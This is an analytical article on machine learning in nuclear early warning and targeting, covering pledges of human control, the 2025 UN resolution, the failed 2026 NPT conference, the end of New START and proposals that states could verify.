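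The optimists' case is strongest for software that works early in the processing, handles frequent and well-understood errors such as glare, and uses only its own sensor's data. A radar with different software, or an officer who can see the output of both, could still catch its mistakes. Pessimists have more reason to worry about software that delivers a single verdict on whether a nuclear attack is under way, because it would have no real example to learn from and its users would have little time to question it.

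The risk of war also depends on how governments use the time they save. A government is safer if it uses two extra minutes to check the radar again or telephone the other capital. But if it launches its own missiles two minutes earlier, it gives up time in which officers could discover a mistake, as they did in 1979 and 1980.

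## What rules and agreements limit AI in nuclear warning and targeting?

No treaty limits the use of machine learning in nuclear warning or in the search for an adversary's launchers. Governments have promised that people will keep control of nuclear weapons, but most of these promises concern the decision to launch. A government could keep these promises while relying on software to detect an attack.

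### What governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed human control in some form, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. It lists no such statement from Israel or North Korea.

The United States, Britain and France made the broadest pledge in August 2022, in a joint paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement under which most states renounce nuclear weapons. They promised human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. A missile warning informs such a decision, so the pledge, read strictly, would cover it.

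France, Britain and the United States still stand by the pledge. France repeated it on behalf of all three at the UN on 31 October 2025, in an *Explanation of vote* (2025), after Britain and the United States had changed governments. In May 2026 the Trump administration also promised to keep a human in the loop in all cases for "informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

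In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement does not cover anything that happens before that decision. Neither government appears to have withdrawn it, and each has since endorsed human control separately. But the statement is not a treaty, and President Donald Trump and Xi do not appear to have repeated it together.

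The United States also has section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025 (U.S. Congress, *Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence*), which states that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". This principle applies after the president has decided, so it does not cover the warning that led to the decision. The provision is still law, but it sets no test for software and no penalty.

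The same section supports using AI to strengthen the security of early warning networks. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, says in its statement *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy allows AI in early warning itself. The text is less explicit, since protecting a network from hackers is different from letting software classify launches, but nothing in it forbids that kind of classification.

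### The UN resolution of 2025

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the first UN resolution on AI in nuclear command and control. The Assembly demanded that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. It urged nuclear states to publish policies stating that these systems will not by themselves start a decision to use nuclear weapons. The resolution is not legally binding. Mexico, which proposed it, told delegates that it created no new mechanism or process, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

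No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. The UN General Assembly's disarmament committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Bjertén and Varella (2025, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*) list the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The full Assembly then adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions, according to the Assembly's voting record. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

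France, Britain and the United States objected that the text did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits. Their objection had some merit, because the opportunities the text mentions are for disarmament, such as verifying that states have given up weapons, not for better warning. But they repeated their pledge of human control in the same speech. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, suggests that nuclear states wanted to stop even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct.

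Russia argued that the nuclear states should discuss the subject among themselves first. Pakistan complained that the resolution left out risks beyond command and control and did not account for differences in how nuclear states run their systems and what they disclose about them.

The United States also opposed a wider resolution on military AI, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the US objection to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The Assembly passed the resolution by 167 votes to 5. It led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026, the first UN gathering on military AI, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026).

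### What the 2026 NPT conference did

The NPT's members meet every five years to review the treaty. Their 2026 conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. The main cause was a dispute over Iran, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

Even if the 2026 NPT Review Conference had reached consensus, it would not have produced a pledge on human control over nuclear weapons. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the first draft mentioned keeping human control, but negotiators later removed this. The final draft mentioned only discussions about the risks and benefits of emerging technologies. InDepthNews blames Russia alone for opposing the AI language, but no other public account appears to confirm this. In *2026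 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, Flatoff and Kimball (2026) write that the treaty's five recognised nuclear states worked together to remove specific commitments on their weapons.

### A person decides, but a model gave the warning

Suppose sunlight reflects off high clouds, as it did in 1983, and a classifier labels the reflections as missiles. Another program merges this result with radar data and reports a 97% chance of attack. An officer reads the figure to the president, who orders retaliation, and missile crews carry out the order. People make the decision and fire the missiles, but their only evidence of an attack is a model's incorrect output.

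| Commitment | What people must control | Would this launch break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| US defence act, section 1638 | Carrying out the president's decision | Probably not |
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Actions critical to informing or executing the decision | Unclear: an officer was involved but could not check the figure |
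| UN General Assembly, 2025 (not binding) | Command, control and communications systems | Unclear: the text does not name warning systems |

In 2012 the Pentagon defined "human in the loop" for weapons to mean that a person must select and authorise each target. The definition doesn't specify what evidence that person needs, so an officer who sees only a merged score meets it just as well as one who can also check separate radar data.

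The United States, Britain and France could close part of this gap by defining the word "informing" in their pledge. A definition might, for example, rule out a filter that deletes satellite tracks before anyone sees them but allow one that only labels them as doubtful. The three countries have not published one. This matters in practice because all five nuclear states that the NPT recognises are considering AI for functions that could directly or indirectly affect nuclear decisions, according to a policy brief by the European Leadership Network (2025).

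None of these commitments mentions the search for hidden launchers. A state could use a model to find an adversary's nuclear missiles and still keep its promises as long as a person ordered the strike. If the strike used conventional weapons, promises about nuclear use would not apply. Software that only finds targets can also fall outside Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons.

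On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright warned that AI in "early warning systems" could increase nuclear risks and called on nuclear states to ensure human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the parties' meeting.

### The US-China channel

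The United States prefers to deal with China directly. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, the US representative rejected global governance of AI, while the Chinese representative called for restrictions and close cooperation, according to the Russian news site CNews. That month, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November, but no public account of it appears to exist.

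Neither government appears to have said whether a faulty missile warning would count as an AI incident. If it did, the channel could help a government find out quickly whether a strange event was an accident. The channel would need to reach missile-warning officers within minutes, because a message between AI officials the next morning would be too late.

### What ended with New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It had limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 800 launchers, including bombers. The Arms Control Association's *Diplomats Prepare for Difficult Nonproliferation Treaty Conference* notes that the two countries now have no legally binding limits on their arsenals.

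The treaty gave each side up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. Twice a year they exchanged figures on their missiles, launchers and bases, and they notified each other when weapons moved or changed status. Most of this had stopped before the treaty expired. Inspections ended in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia stopped sending the data in 2023. The expiry removed the legal basis for restarting either. Russia offered to respect the treaty's limits for another year, but that would not have brought back the inspections.

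Each country now depends more on satellites to count the other's missiles, which makes software that analyses satellite images more valuable. Without inspections, the software may also be harder to check, because analysts can no longer compare their own count from images with the number of missiles an inspector confirmed at a base.

New START also barred each side from interfering with the satellites the other used to verify the treaty. That protection has ended too, even though the same satellites can help show that an adversary is not preparing an attack.

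### Which proposals could states verify?

A state can observe another state's launches, silos and satellites from outside, but not the software in its command posts. Compliance with proposed limits on that software would therefore be the hardest to verify.

The Arms Control Association proposes talks on a binding declaration to keep nuclear use under human control. Such a declaration could close the gap in wording if it also covered warning and required officers to see sensor data directly. Other states could check that a government had published the rule, but not that its officers followed it. A visitor to a command post might see a person at a screen without learning what data the software had removed.

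**Shared test standards** would be somewhat easier to check. States could agree to test warning software on glare, unfamiliar rockets and missing sensors, and publish the methods while keeping their data secret. But rare errors take a long time to measure. To be 95% confident that a detector gives no more than one false alarm in 100,000 hours, testers need about 300,000 hours (34 years) of data without a false alarm. Recordings from ten sensors would cut that to about three and a half years, provided the sensors' errors were independent.

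Passing a test also doesn't prove that a command post uses the tested version of a program. Inspectors could check by comparing a short code calculated from the tested program's files with one calculated from the files in use, since the code changes if anyone alters the files. They would need access to the warning computers, which no nuclear state seems likely to allow, and a reason to trust the code those computers displayed.

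**A separate warning channel without AI** would give officers at least one source of sensor data that no machine-learning model had processed. Foreign governments could not easily verify that the channel existed. But a state with this channel would be safer even if its adversary had none, because its officers could catch more mistakes, as officers did in 1979. Of these measures, it is the best one for a government to adopt without waiting for an agreement.

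Launch notification is the easiest measure to verify, because warning satellites detect large missiles, even unannounced ones. A 1988 agreement between Washington and Moscow requires at least 24 hours' notice of test launches of ICBMs and submarine-launched missiles, and it does not depend on New START. More states could join similar arrangements and include space launches. The notice also has to reach the radar crew, which did not happen when Norway launched a research rocket in 1995, so states could send it in a form that warning software reads automatically. An attacker might use a false notice to disguise one missile, but could hardly disguise a mass attack that way.

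The United States and Russia have briefly tried **exchanging warning data**. Around New Year 2000, Russian and American officers in Colorado watched US warning data together in case the millennium computer bug caused a false alarm. In June 2000, Presidents Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow, where officers from both countries would share information on launches around the clock. Disputes over taxes and legal liability delayed the centre, relations between the two countries later worsened, and it never opened.

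Each side could partly verify the shared data by comparing them with its own. The data would be most useful for explaining real launches, such as a research rocket or another country's missile test. They would be much less useful if one side's sensors falsely showed an attack by the other. The other side would report no launch whether or not it had launched a surprise attack, so its report alone would not be evidence either way. Officers who already knew one another might still find an innocent explanation faster.

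**Limits on tracking nuclear forces** would address the fear of a disarming strike most directly, but they would be very hard to verify. Other states can count radar satellites in orbit, but they cannot tell whether analysts use the images to follow nuclear launchers or to watch an ordinary battlefield. Under a ban on sending attack submarines into waters where an adversary keeps its missile submarines, the adversary could prove a violation only by revealing that it had detected the intruder, and perhaps how.

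States could limit the number of launchers instead of limiting how they are tracked. The Arms Control Association suggests that the five nuclear states recognised by the NPT stop adding long-range launchers. It counts fewer than 800 each for the United States and Russia, about 550 for China, and about 96 for France and Britain together. It argues that states could verify the freeze with their own means of monitoring. But counting mobile launchers requires some of the surveillance that a limit on tracking would restrict.

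The 1991 START treaty offers a possible compromise. It let each side ask the other to display some of its road-mobile launchers in the open so that satellites could count them. Each side could then confirm the number without tracking the vehicles for the rest of the year.

### Why nuclear states resist limits

Russia says it accepts human control but opposes putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them. The objection is reasonable, but Russia's own assurance that human judgement plays a "decisive role" in its nuclear forces is just as vague. The nuclear states could answer the objection by agreeing on definitions, yet the Arms Control Association reports no active talks among the major ones on how to put human control into practice.

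China rejects joint arms control talks with the United States and Russia because it thinks the country with the largest arsenal should disarm first. At the NPT conference, China's disarmament chief accused an unnamed country, clearly the United States, of trying to shift its responsibilities onto others. He said "China has no interest" in the talks that country proposed. A freeze on launchers would also leave China with fewer than the United States or Russia. The United States wants China included and criticises China's rapid build-up.

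All of these states also have a military reason to refuse. A published description of a warning system could help an adversary deceive it, and a state that gave up tracking launchers would lose a possible advantage in war. Launch notification is a much smaller concession because it doesn't require access to secret software or restrict sensors.
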